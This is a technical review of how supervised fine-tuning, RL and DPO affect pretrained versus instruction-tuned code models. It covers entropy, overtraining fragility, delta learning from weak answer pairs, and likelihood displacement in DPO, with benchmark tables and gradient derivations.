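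The scores are also inconsistent. The Qwen version with the most SFT finished at 55.3%, above its supposed peak of 48.1%. Both figures come from the same 40 problems, with 20 samples per problem during training and 128 afterward, but the number of samples shouldn't shift the average. In the 128-sample evaluation, the versions with the least and most SFT differ by only 4.4 points after RL, and with 40 problems the standard error of a single score can be nearly 8 points. The direction of the effect mostly holds, since the version with the most SFT lost 14.8 points of pass@10 and the one with the least lost 6.7, but the drop from 80.6% to 48.1% probably exaggerates its size.

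The study tested RL rather than DPO on two small models, and only one showed the reversal. Aphale and Liu also applied the signal formula to pass rates on the test problems, but the groups came from a separate set of training problems. Those problems were chosen so that a version from the middle of the range passed between 1 and 14 of 16 attempts.

### More SFT before RL in mathematics

Other evidence that SFT can go on too long comes from mathematics. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT and then RL. For Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct, the score before RL kept rising for up to four passes through the SFT data, but passes beyond the second didn't improve the score after RL. For the pretrained Qwen3 4B, SFT raised the score before RL but lowered the score after RL.

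Pass@64 after SFT predicted the ranking after RL much better than pass@1 did. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rank correlation with the score after RL was 0.95 for pass@64 and 0.75 for pass@1. Rising loss on held-out examples was another good warning sign. By that standard, the SFT added in the pathway study was not obviously excessive, because Sivapiran and Uddin stopped at about the point where held-out loss levelled off. The developers' earlier instruction tuning could still have gone too far.

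Liu and colleagues come closest to showing that the state of the weights is the cause. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with either 2 or 32 passes of SFT on mathematics. Entropy was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. RL then raised the average benchmark score from 9.1 to 17.0 for the model with 2 passes, but only from 10.0 to 14.9 for the model with 32. During RL, the model with 32 passes had larger gradients, yet its weights moved less.

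Liu and colleagues then averaged the weights of the overtrained model equally with those of the pretrained one before starting RL. This raised the final score to 17.0, and also resetting the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions to their pretrained values raised it to 17.5. The repaired model scored only 5.4 before RL, so it had lost much of its gains from SFT, but it still finished ahead. This is good evidence that very long SFT can hinder RL. But 32 passes is far more than normal instruction tuning, and the same repair raised the final score of the model trained for 2 passes by only 0.6 points.

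Ding and colleagues found that a lot of SFT before RL is useful. They got their best results with Qwen2.5 7B by starting RL once held-out loss had levelled off or begun to rise slightly. On their mathematics benchmarks, they estimated that RL alone could reach at most 74.3. SFT alone reached 76.9, and RL after it added more. They used up to 889,000 worked solutions, while Aphale and Liu repeated 5,000 problems, so the harm may come from repeating a small dataset rather than from SFT itself. In the Nemotron runs by Ficek and colleagues, the model with the most SFT also ended with the highest score.

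### Stiff or fragile?

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report that longer training can make a model easier to damage rather than harder to change. They studied pretraining, not SFT, by giving the same kind of instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion-token version before tuning, but scored up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval afterward. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

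To find the cause, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of much smaller models. Noise of the same size did more harm the longer a model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, including on Python code, had the same effect. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but could also keep the model from learning the new task well.

Longer pretraining can't by itself explain the gap between the pathways, because each instruction-tuned model had the same pretraining as its pretrained counterpart. But if instruction tuning adds to the same fragility, that would explain why scores sometimes fall, which neither stiffness nor a lack of headroom can explain. It would also fit the early collapse of the Qwen model in Aphale and Liu's RL runs. None of these studies measured whether an instruction-tuned code model is more sensitive to noise than its pretrained version,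 although the test would take little compute.

### Instruction-tuned models that learned well

The Intern-S1 team had to choose between pretrained and instruction-tuned models as the starting point for its open multimodal model for scientific work. In trials with a small model, the two did about equally well after further training, except on a coding benchmark, where the instruction-tuned one did better. The team suspected that instruction tuning had added real programming skill. On mathematics problems, entropy at the start of RL was 0.19 for the pretrained model and 0.15 for the instruction-tuned one. The team judged from experience that adjusting the RL settings could usually make up for a difference that small.

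In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models to update code for new versions of software libraries. The reward fell for the first few hundred steps, mainly because the models followed the required answer format less reliably. After that, the instruction-tuned models learned faster than their pretrained counterparts, though Wu and colleagues give no figures for this comparison.

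They do give final scores for two instruction-tuned models that were also in the pathway study. On CodeUpdateArena, a benchmark of programming tasks that involve changed library functions, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rose from 67.3% to 78.7% and DeepSeek-Coder 7B from 59.1% to 63.6%. Sivapiran and Uddin's alignment changed neither model's HumanEval score by more than 2.5 points. The same released models can improve substantially when the task and the training signal are different.

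The form of the reward mattered a great deal. Pass@1 on CodeUpdateArena rose by 1.1 points when Wu and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the target code, and by 7.4 points when they gave partial credit for similar code. With exact matching, many groups contained no match and so gave GRPO no signal. Partial credit gave different scores to samples that exact matching had scored the same, without any change to the model's entropy.

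### How much of this applies to DPO?

In DPO on fixed pairs, the dataset already contains the better answer, so the model doesn't have to produce it as it does in RL. Every pair also starts with the same weight, no matter how similar the model's own samples would be. The 8.3% threshold therefore has no counterpart in the pathway study's DPO runs.

Low entropy becomes a problem again if the instruction-tuned model has to write its own preference pairs, or if a developer collects new pairs between rounds of DPO. The problem may still be manageable, since Miao and colleagues' instruction-tuned models all improved with small sets of their own pairs.

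Changes in the weights are more likely to carry over to DPO, because any kind of update could damage a fragile model. None of these experiments tested this, and Kang and colleagues list both DPO and programming as open questions. The direct evidence from preference training gives little support to the idea that instruction tuning makes a model harder to change. When trained on CodeDPO's preference pairs, instruction-tuned models gained about as many points as pretrained ones.

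Running DPO on the same preference pairs from both the base model and the instruction-tuned model, and measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model before and after, could settle this. If the instruction-tuned model changed less, it would be harder to change. If it changed just as much and still scored worse, the cause would have to be either that it loses ability easily when changed or the training itself. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 looks more like the second case, since its CODAL score rose by more than a point while its HumanEval score fell.

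## Does the preference data teach the model anything new?

Preference data can fail to help an instruction-tuned model if it repeats what the model has already learned, or if its preferred answers are worse than the ones the model already writes. Repetition explains little in the pathway study, since Llama 3, the instruction-tuned model that gained most on CODAL, had almost certainly been through preference training already. Weak preferred answers are a more serious problem, but mostly when the model is trained to imitate them in SFT. DPO can still improve the model with the same answers if they are paired with clearly worse ones.

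### Prompts the model has already seen

The Tülu 3 paper tested whether preference prompts should be new to the model. It compared a preference set made from 100,000 prompts used in SFT with one made from unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave a slightly higher average score after DPO. The result was reversed for prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where the average was 62.3 with reused prompts alone and 61.6 with both reused and new prompts.

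Extra pairs on the same prompts also helped little. The developers took about 64,000 prompts with four answers each and combined the answers into as many as 383,000 pairs. The average score stayed about the same, and scores on a few benchmarks fell slightly.

DPO can still improve code performance a lot when it reuses prompts from SFT. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later family of open models from the same institute. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. About 85% of the DPO prompts for the Instruct models came from sources also used for SFT, including all 41,647 programming prompts. The table shows pass@1 before and after DPO, in percent.

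| Model | HumanEval+: SFT | DPO | MBPP+: SFT | DPO | LiveCodeBench: SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 69.8 | 72.9 | 56.5 | 55.9 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 80.8 | 85.7 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 88.2 | 91.4 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 67.8 | 75.1 |

The 32B Instruct model improved on all three benchmarks, by 14 points on the hardest. The 7B Instruct model's results were mixed. In a separate test, increasing the share of programming prompts lowered the code scores. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the subject of the prompts poorly predicts what a model learns from the preference pairs.

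### Answers and tests the model has already used

In the pathway study, DPO reuses answers as well as prompts from SFT. Each model had already trained on all the chosen answers, which leaves DPO less room to raise their probability. But this happened in both pathways, so it can't explain why their results differ.

The test results used to label preference pairs may also repeat information the model got from SFT. Many developers prepare SFT data by rejection sampling, which means drawing several answers to a prompt and keeping only the best. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes a pipeline in which a language model picked the best of several candidate answers and a sandbox generated and ran unit tests to check code. A model tuned on such data has already benefited from the same kind of pass/fail signal that test-labelled preference pairs contain.

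In theory, the rejected program adds nothing, because a model that had unlimited samples of its own passing programs and learned to imitate them perfectly would stop writing failing ones. But real models learn from a few thousand examples and have to generalize to new problems, where an example of a mistake may help. Miao and colleagues' results support this, since DPO did better than SFT trained on the passing answers alone.

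*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) suggests that preference data can hurt an instruction-tuned model by being too different from what the model has learned, rather than too similar. The study trained small add-on weights for two pretrained 7B models and their instruction-tuned versions, using either SFT or DPO on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. SFT lowered the score of Mistral 7B Instruct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53.5% to about 51.9%. Vicuna, a tuned version of LLaMA-1, had a similar loss, and the study suggests this happened because the original instruction data resembled the benchmarks and the new data did not.

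With DPO, the same study found the reverse of the pathway pattern. A separate model scored replies to provocative prompts, giving less toxic replies higher scores. Training on the harmlessness pairs raised Mistral 7B Instruct's score from 1.27 to 3.52 but lowered the pretrained Mistral 7B's score from 1.26 to −3.70. The pretrained model had no SFT before DPO, unlike the pretrained models in the pathway study. None of the benchmarks tested programming.

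### Which Instruct models had already had preference training?

If overlap were the main problem, models that had already been through preference training should gain least from more of it. The five instruction-tuned models in the pathway study differ in this respect:

- Qwen2.5-Coder had DPO on code. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, its developers labelled self-contained programs with generated tests and let a language model judge more complex code. They then mixed these pairs with general preference data.
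- Llama 3 almost certainly had preference training too. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, cite Meta's report on Llama 3 as an example of modern preference learning.
- DeepSeek-Coder apparently had none. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes instruction tuning on 2 billion tokens, with no preference stage. This covers the 1.3B model. The 7B model in the pathway study is a later version, 1.5, and its tuning may have been different.
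- Code Llama probably had none either. *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (2024) lists its tuning data as a proprietary set of dialogues and 14,000 programming questions with answers written by Llama 2 70B. These are example answers, not preference pairs, though an aligned model's answers can pass on some of its preferences.

The next table sets this history beside the results of Sivapiran and Uddin.

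| Instruction-tuned model | Earlier preference training | CODAL: start | CODAL: after DPO | HumanEval change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Almost certain | 5.42 | 6.53 | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Yes, including code | 7.59 | 7.58 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | None described | 3.35 | 3.32 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Unclear | 6.19 | 6.20 | +1.2 |
| Code Llama 7B | Apparently none | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.8 |

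Overlap with earlier preference training can't alone explain these results. Llama 3 gained more than a point on CODAL even though it had already had such training, while DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which had apparently had none and had plenty of room to improve, showed no gain.

Preference data may still add little when it closely overlaps with what a model has already been trained on. Llama 3 is a general-purpose model, and its earlier preference data may have included little about code style or explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder had already learned from test-labelled programs. The functional pairs gave it more of the same kind of data, and its HumanEval score didn't change. But Qwen2.5-Coder also had the highest starting scores, so its result doesn't show whether the cause was this overlap or a lack of room to improve.

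Geng and colleagues provide some indirect support for overlap outside programming. When they used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of weak models' answers, its average over eight benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which was built from the same pretrained Llama model but had no preference training, gained between 2.1 and 6.2 points from other sets of weak pairs. But the pairs and the set of benchmarks were different, so earlier preference training may not be the reason Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained less.

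### Who wrote the answers in the pathway study?

It is unclear which model generated the answers in the pathway study, so we can't tell whether the chosen ones were good enough for the instruction-tuned models. Sivapiran and Uddin write that a "base model" generated the instructions and answers. That usually means the pretrained model, but their results tables also use "Base" for the instruction-tuned versions' starting scores. Elsewhere they describe all the pairs as self-generated. But each model family has two starting models, and they list one functional and one non-functional dataset per family. If both models shared those datasets, the pairs can't have been self-generated for both.

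If the pretrained model wrote the answers, the instruction-tuned model was trained for 120,000 steps to imitate a weaker version of itself. The tests would have removed incorrect programs, but not clumsy or badly explained ones. They would also have skewed the data toward easy tasks, since those are the tasks a weaker model passes.

If the instruction-tuned model wrote the answers instead, it trained on its own output, while the pretrained model trained on answers from a stronger model. Either way, the answers were better relative to the pretrained model's level than to the instruction-tuned model's. Part of the gap between the pathways could therefore come from the data, even if both models were equally able to learn.

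When the instruction-tuned Llama 3 was trained to imitate the chosen answers, its CODAL readability score fell from 6.03 to 4.52, which is consistent with those answers being harder to read than its own. DPO on the same pairs then raised the score to 6.45, above the original 6.03. Each dimension has 100 problems, so if ratings have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the standard error of a difference is about 0.4. Both changes are much larger than that, although some of the fall could come from answers that the judge failed to rate.

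Qwen2.5-Coder's average, by contrast, barely changed after SFT on about 72,000 non-functional examples, going from 7.59 to 7.58. Two passes through answers from a much weaker model should have lowered it more, unless the training was too light to change the model much.

### When imitation hurts and DPO helps

Ettinger and colleagues tested this directly on a 7B Think model that had finished SFT, and found the same contrast between SFT and DPO. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. They then trained the model further, either with SFT on the chosen answers alone or with DPO on the pairs. Scores are in percent.

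| Model | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen answers) | 90.9 | 89.6 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected answers) | 14.8 | 34.4 | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 88.1 | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| After more SFT, on the chosen answers | 83.4 | 55.1 | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 91.5 | 72.6 | 72.9 |

Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 11.9 points, while DPO with the same chosen answers raised it by 5.6. The difference must therefore come from the rejected answers and the loss function.

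Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the chosen answers were weaker than the data the model had already seen in SFT. That is possible but not obvious, because Qwen3 32B scores far above the model being trained on its answers. One difference is that, for many of the SFT programming problems, they sampled up to 16 answers from another strong model and kept only those that passed generated tests. They filtered the chosen DPO answers by topic and for signs of another model's identity, but describe no tests for them. The extra SFT may also have disrupted a way of reasoning the model had already learned.

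DPO helped the model solve new problems, as well as making it more reliable on those it could already solve. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, it raised the share solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. The chosen answers came from a stronger model, so this fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can gain new abilities from another model's work.

### Learning from the difference between weak answers

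A cleaner test requires chosen answers that are no better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues ran several such tests. In the simplest, they counted the bold section headings in answers from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which used an average of 5.9 per answer. They then trained the model to produce more headings, using answers with a known number of them.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings after training |
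|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the number of headings in the examples. With DPO, the model learned that more headings are better and used far more than any example in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. Geng and colleagues call the general idea the delta learning hypothesis. It holds that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model can already write.

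Code comments could become excessive in the same way as the headings. If chosen programs tend to have more comments than rejected ones, DPO may teach the model to add far more comments than are useful.

Next they had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts. Its answers became the chosen ones, and answers from the 3B model in the same family became the rejected ones, so no chosen answer was better than what the 8B model could already write. SFT on its own answers lowered HumanEval+ from 81.6 to 78.0, while DPO raised it to 82.2 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 80.5. The average over eight benchmarks followed the same pattern, going from 63.9 to 62.7 with SFT, 64.3 with DPO and 63.2 with reversed DPO.

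On HumanEval+, SFT solves about six fewer problems and DPO about one more, so only the drop from SFT is worth much attention. It shows that an instruction-tuned model can get worse at code when it is fine-tuned on its own answers. The drops after SFT in the pathway study therefore don't prove that the chosen answers came from a weaker model.

### Does this work for code?

In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3 8B. The original recipe used answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters, rated by GPT-4o. The new recipe used no ratings. The chosen answer came from a model of at most 3 billion parameters, and the rejected one came from the next smaller model in the same family.

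| Preference pairs | HumanEval+ of the model writing chosen answers | HumanEval after DPO | HumanEval+ after DPO | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | – | 86.2 | 79.8 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 76.8 | 84.7 | 81.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 83.7 | 78.1 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 87.4 | 84.4 | 81.7 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 84.7 | 80.8 | 63.0 |

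Training on the best weak pairs worked as well on average as training on the original data. In mathematics, pairs whose chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B raised Tülu 3's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, well above Llama's own score of 75.7.

The code results are much less impressive. HumanEval scores fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points with all four datasets, while HumanEval+ scores rose by one or two points with three of them. All of these changes could be due to chance. The Qwen2.5 3B answers weren't weak for code either, since that model scores higher than Tülu 3 on both benchmarks. So there is good evidence that DPO can train a model to outperform its teachers in mathematics and chat, but the code results mainly show that weaker answers did little harm.

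The bottom row also makes the Tülu 3 loss at 8B less certain than two earlier evaluations suggested. Lambert and colleagues had measured a fall on HumanEval+ with DPO, but Geng and colleagues found a one-point rise when they evaluated the released SFT and DPO models themselves.

### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression, where a model sorts inputs $x$ into two classes. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $y_c$, over those of a worse teacher, $y_r$. The loss for one input is

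$$-\big(\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

The student learns only from inputs on which the teachers disagree, because the two terms cancel when they agree. On those inputs exactly one teacher is right, and it is more often the better one. For example, if the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 46% of inputs, and the better teacher is right on about 61% of those.

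A student that is already right 80% of the time would get worse by copying either teacher. The preference loss instead moves it in the direction of the difference between the better teacher and the worse one. Errors that the teachers share cancel out, and the remaining difference points on average toward the correct rule.

The strength of this useful signal is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

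where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student match the correct rule, with 1 for a perfect match. Training helps if the signal outweighs the teacher errors that happen to reinforce the student's own. In a model with many parameters, such coincidences are rare. For the student and teachers above, at least 90% of teacher pairs are good enough once there are more than 2,000 parameters. Training for too long still does harm, because the student eventually picks up the teachers' errors.

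The factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ shrinks as the student improves. With the same two teachers, the signal is about 0.096 for a student that is right 80% of the time and 0.007 for one that is right 95% of the time. So a strong model can learn much less than a weak one from the same preference pairs, even if both are equally easy to train. A language model is far more complicated than this, but the result is consistent with the smaller gains of instruction-tuned models.

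### How different must the two answers be?

Geng and colleagues measured the effect of the difference between chosen and rejected answers by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models. They always treated the larger model's answer as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Average performance after DPO rose with the rating gap until the gap reached about 0.55, and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered less, and improving them added little once they were about as good as the trained model's own.

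Two datasets made the 8B model worse. Both paired answers from the 72B model with answers from a 32B or 14B model. The rejected answers were probably better than what the 8B model could write, so DPO pushed it away from good answers.

Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem when they updated an older preference pipeline for the Instruct models. They used better models to write the answers and a better judge to rate them, but got no improvement over their old data. Nearly all the answers were now good, so the preferred and rejected ones differed little. The researchers then deliberately made the rejected answers worse. The table shows pass@1 on the two code benchmarks, in percent.

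| Preference data for a 7B Instruct model | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 69.3 | 17.9 | 51.9 |
| Older preference data | 73.7 | 12.7 | 55.5 |
| Newer models and judge | 71.5 | 14.7 | 55.4 |
| Same, with some weak models added | 74.3 | 18.2 | 56.3 |
| Same, with the worst answer always rejected | 75.2 | 19.1 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 73.9 | 22.0 | 57.6 |

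DPO lowered the LiveCodeBench score with both the older data and the first update, but raised it slightly when the rejected answers were worse. Every row used the same starting model, so this is another case in which the preference data determined whether an instruction-tuned model improved.

The functional pairs in the pathway study may have had too little contrast of this kind. One program in each pair passes its tests and the other fails, but both came from the same model, so they are probably alike in most other respects. A program can also fail because of one wrong character or a faulty test, in which case the model has little to learn from the pair beyond that single problem.

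### Does the model need to see its own answers?

Pairs of the model's own answers have an advantage because the rejected answers contain mistakes that it really makes. A strong model would seldom write the programs of a 0.6B model, so making them less likely should change little. In tests for Tülu 3, its developers used the same prompts for three sets of pairs: one with answers from other models only, one in which the SFT model wrote one answer in every pair, and a mixture. Including the SFT model's own (on-policy) answers gave better average scores.

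For code, Miao and colleagues swapped datasets between two models and also found an advantage for on-policy data, but only of a few points. The largest gains came from off-policy pairs, namely CodeDPO's and the Qwen3 pairs that raised Olmo 3's LiveCodeBench score. In both cases, neither answer came from the model being trained, a stronger model wrote the chosen answers, and the rejected ones were clearly worse. A large, reliable difference in quality seems to make up for unfamiliar answers, perhaps because the model learns something general about good programs and not just which particular mistakes to avoid. On-policy data may still be better at preserving other abilities, which benchmarks of the trained skill don't measure.

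In the pathway study, if the two versions in each family shared a dataset, the pairs were on-policy for at most one of them. Even that version went through another long round of SFT before DPO, which moved it away from its original answers.

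## Why can preference training make correct code less likely?

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the likelihoods of two answers, measured relative to a reference model, so it can fall while the correct program becomes less likely. Several groups have seen this in chat models. Code looks especially vulnerable because a passing and a failing program may be almost identical. Versions of DPO that avoid penalizing the shared text usually score a few points higher than plain DPO. But they help pretrained models at least as much as instruction-tuned ones, so this weakness in the loss doesn't by itself explain the difference in results between the two pathways.

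### The gradient, term by term

For one preference pair, let $u=\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}$ be the quantity inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, where $\rho$ is again an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out when we differentiate with respect to the parameters. The chain rule then gives

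$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The constant $\beta$ and the factor $\sigma(-u)$ scale both pushes. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is one half at the first step, when $u$ is zero, and shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

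The loss can't distinguish between raising the chosen answer and lowering the rejected one further. With $\beta=0.1$, these three outcomes all reduce it from 0.69 to 0.24:

| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Effect on the chosen program |
|---|---|---|
| +6.5 | −6.5 | About 670 times more likely |
| 0 | −13 | No change |
| −6 | −19 | About 400 times less likely |

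The two pushes have the same weight in the formula, but they can differ greatly in size. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, then for an answer whose next token is $v$,

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(v)}{\partial z_k}=\mathbf{1}[k=v]-\pi(k)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=v]$ is 1 if $k$ is that token and 0 otherwise. The push on the token's own logit is therefore $1-\pi(v)$. It is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01.

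### One wrong token

This function adds the numbers from 1 to $n$:

```python
def total(n):
    s, i = 0, 1
    while i <= n:
        s += i
        i += 1
    return s
```

Suppose the rejected program differs only in using `<` instead of `<=`. It stops one number early, so `total(3)` returns 3 instead of 6.

The two programs are identical up to the comparison, so their gradients for those tokens cancel exactly. At the comparison, one program has `<=` and the other has `<`, but the preceding text is the same. The $\pi(k)$ terms therefore cancel, and the pair provides a useful update that raises the logit of `<=` and lowers that of `<` by the same amount.

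After the comparison operator, the two programs have the same tokens again, but the text before those tokens differs, so the gradients no longer cancel exactly. DPO rewards the ending after `<=` and penalises the same ending after `<`. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, derive this result and argue that the penalty is a mistake, because an error in one line doesn't make the following lines wrong. In their example, a 17-line program fails only because of line 16, but DPO also penalises the correct return statement in line 17.

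The penalty can spread to the correct program because the two contexts are so similar. An update that makes `s += i` less likely after the wrong comparison may also make it less likely after the right one. Suppose about 15 tokens follow the comparison, and training changes the probabilities like this:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `<=` at the comparison | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| `<` at the comparison | 0.09 | 0.04 |
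| Each later token, following `<=` | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Each later token, following `<` | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The model is now better at choosing the operator, but its chance of writing the rest of the correct program exactly as shown has fallen from 77% to 20%. The loss still falls, from 0.69 to 0.49, and about four fifths of the gain in margin comes from the ending, which contains no error.

A fall in the probability of one exact text lowers the pass rate only if the lost probability goes to programs that fail. The model may instead have shifted towards `s = s + i`, which is just as correct.

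### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that even in a test set, both chosen and rejected answers became much less likely after DPO.

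Pal and colleagues had already reported that the probability of chosen answers fell, in their 2024 paper on DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal's group linked this drop to pairs with a low edit distance, where a few changes turn one answer into the other. They suggested adding a term to the loss to keep up the probability of the chosen answer. If edit distance were the cause, pairs like the two versions of `total` would be among the most likely to produce the drop.

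Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't require long answers or many examples. They trained three models to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token, then ran DPO on one prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted to variants such as "yes", so the change was harmless.

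If training adjusted the logits directly, the chosen token couldn't become less likely, because the update at a shared position always favours it. But a model computes each logit as the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and a vector for the token. Training moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and what remains may point towards some other token. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so their difference can point towards "Yes". The vectors for `<=` and `<` may also be similar, though the experiment didn't include code.

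For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, by training models on sets of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. The ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement perfectly, and in the sets with the lowest scores the chosen answers became more likely. Edit distance predicted almost nothing. This counts against Pal and colleagues' explanation for chat, but less so for code, where pairs that differ in a single token are much more common.

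Razin and colleagues also tried to make the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the pathway study, refuse unsafe requests more often by training it on pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals, so it was trained to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented the fall by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less. So displacement can badly damage an instruction-tuned model even when it trains on its own answers. They also point out that DPO often improves general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there.

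### What earlier SFT changes

Every pair has a weight of one half at the first DPO step, regardless of earlier SFT. DPO therefore starts by giving pairs the model already ranks correctly as much weight as pairs it ranks incorrectly.

When SFT has made the chosen answer nearly certain, preference training pushes the rejected answer down much harder than it pushes the chosen answer up. If a chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the upward push on its logit at the first step is $0.25\beta$. At 0.99, it is only $0.005\beta$. A rejected token with a probability of 0.01 gets a downward push of $0.495\beta$, about a hundred times as large.

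This applies only after the two programs diverge, since at the first differing token the two pushes on the logits are equal. Closing lines that are nearly certain in both programs also get little push at first. The strong downward push falls on tokens in the rejected program to which the model assigns low probability, such as an odd variable name. If a chosen token loses probability, the upward push on it grows again, which limits the damage.

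SFT isn't necessary for displacement. Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in their single-token experiments when they skipped SFT and started from pretrained models.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked where the lost probability goes. They looked at the downward push alone. A step of size $s$ against token $l$ changes the logits by

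$$\Delta z_l=-s\,(1-\pi(l)),\qquad \Delta z_k=s\,\pi(k)\ \text{ for every other token } k$$

When training penalises a token, the logit of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest token gains most. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the less likely tokens can end up lower than before. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 against the last. The new probabilities are about 0.957, 0.028, 0.013 and 0.002. The penalised token lost less than one percentage point, but the leading token gained nearly six, mostly from the middle two, which training didn't target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

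Pushing down the leading token, by contrast, would lower its probability from 0.90 to 0.886 and raise the probabilities of the other three. This is one reason to prefer on-policy rejected answers, since a model's own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability.

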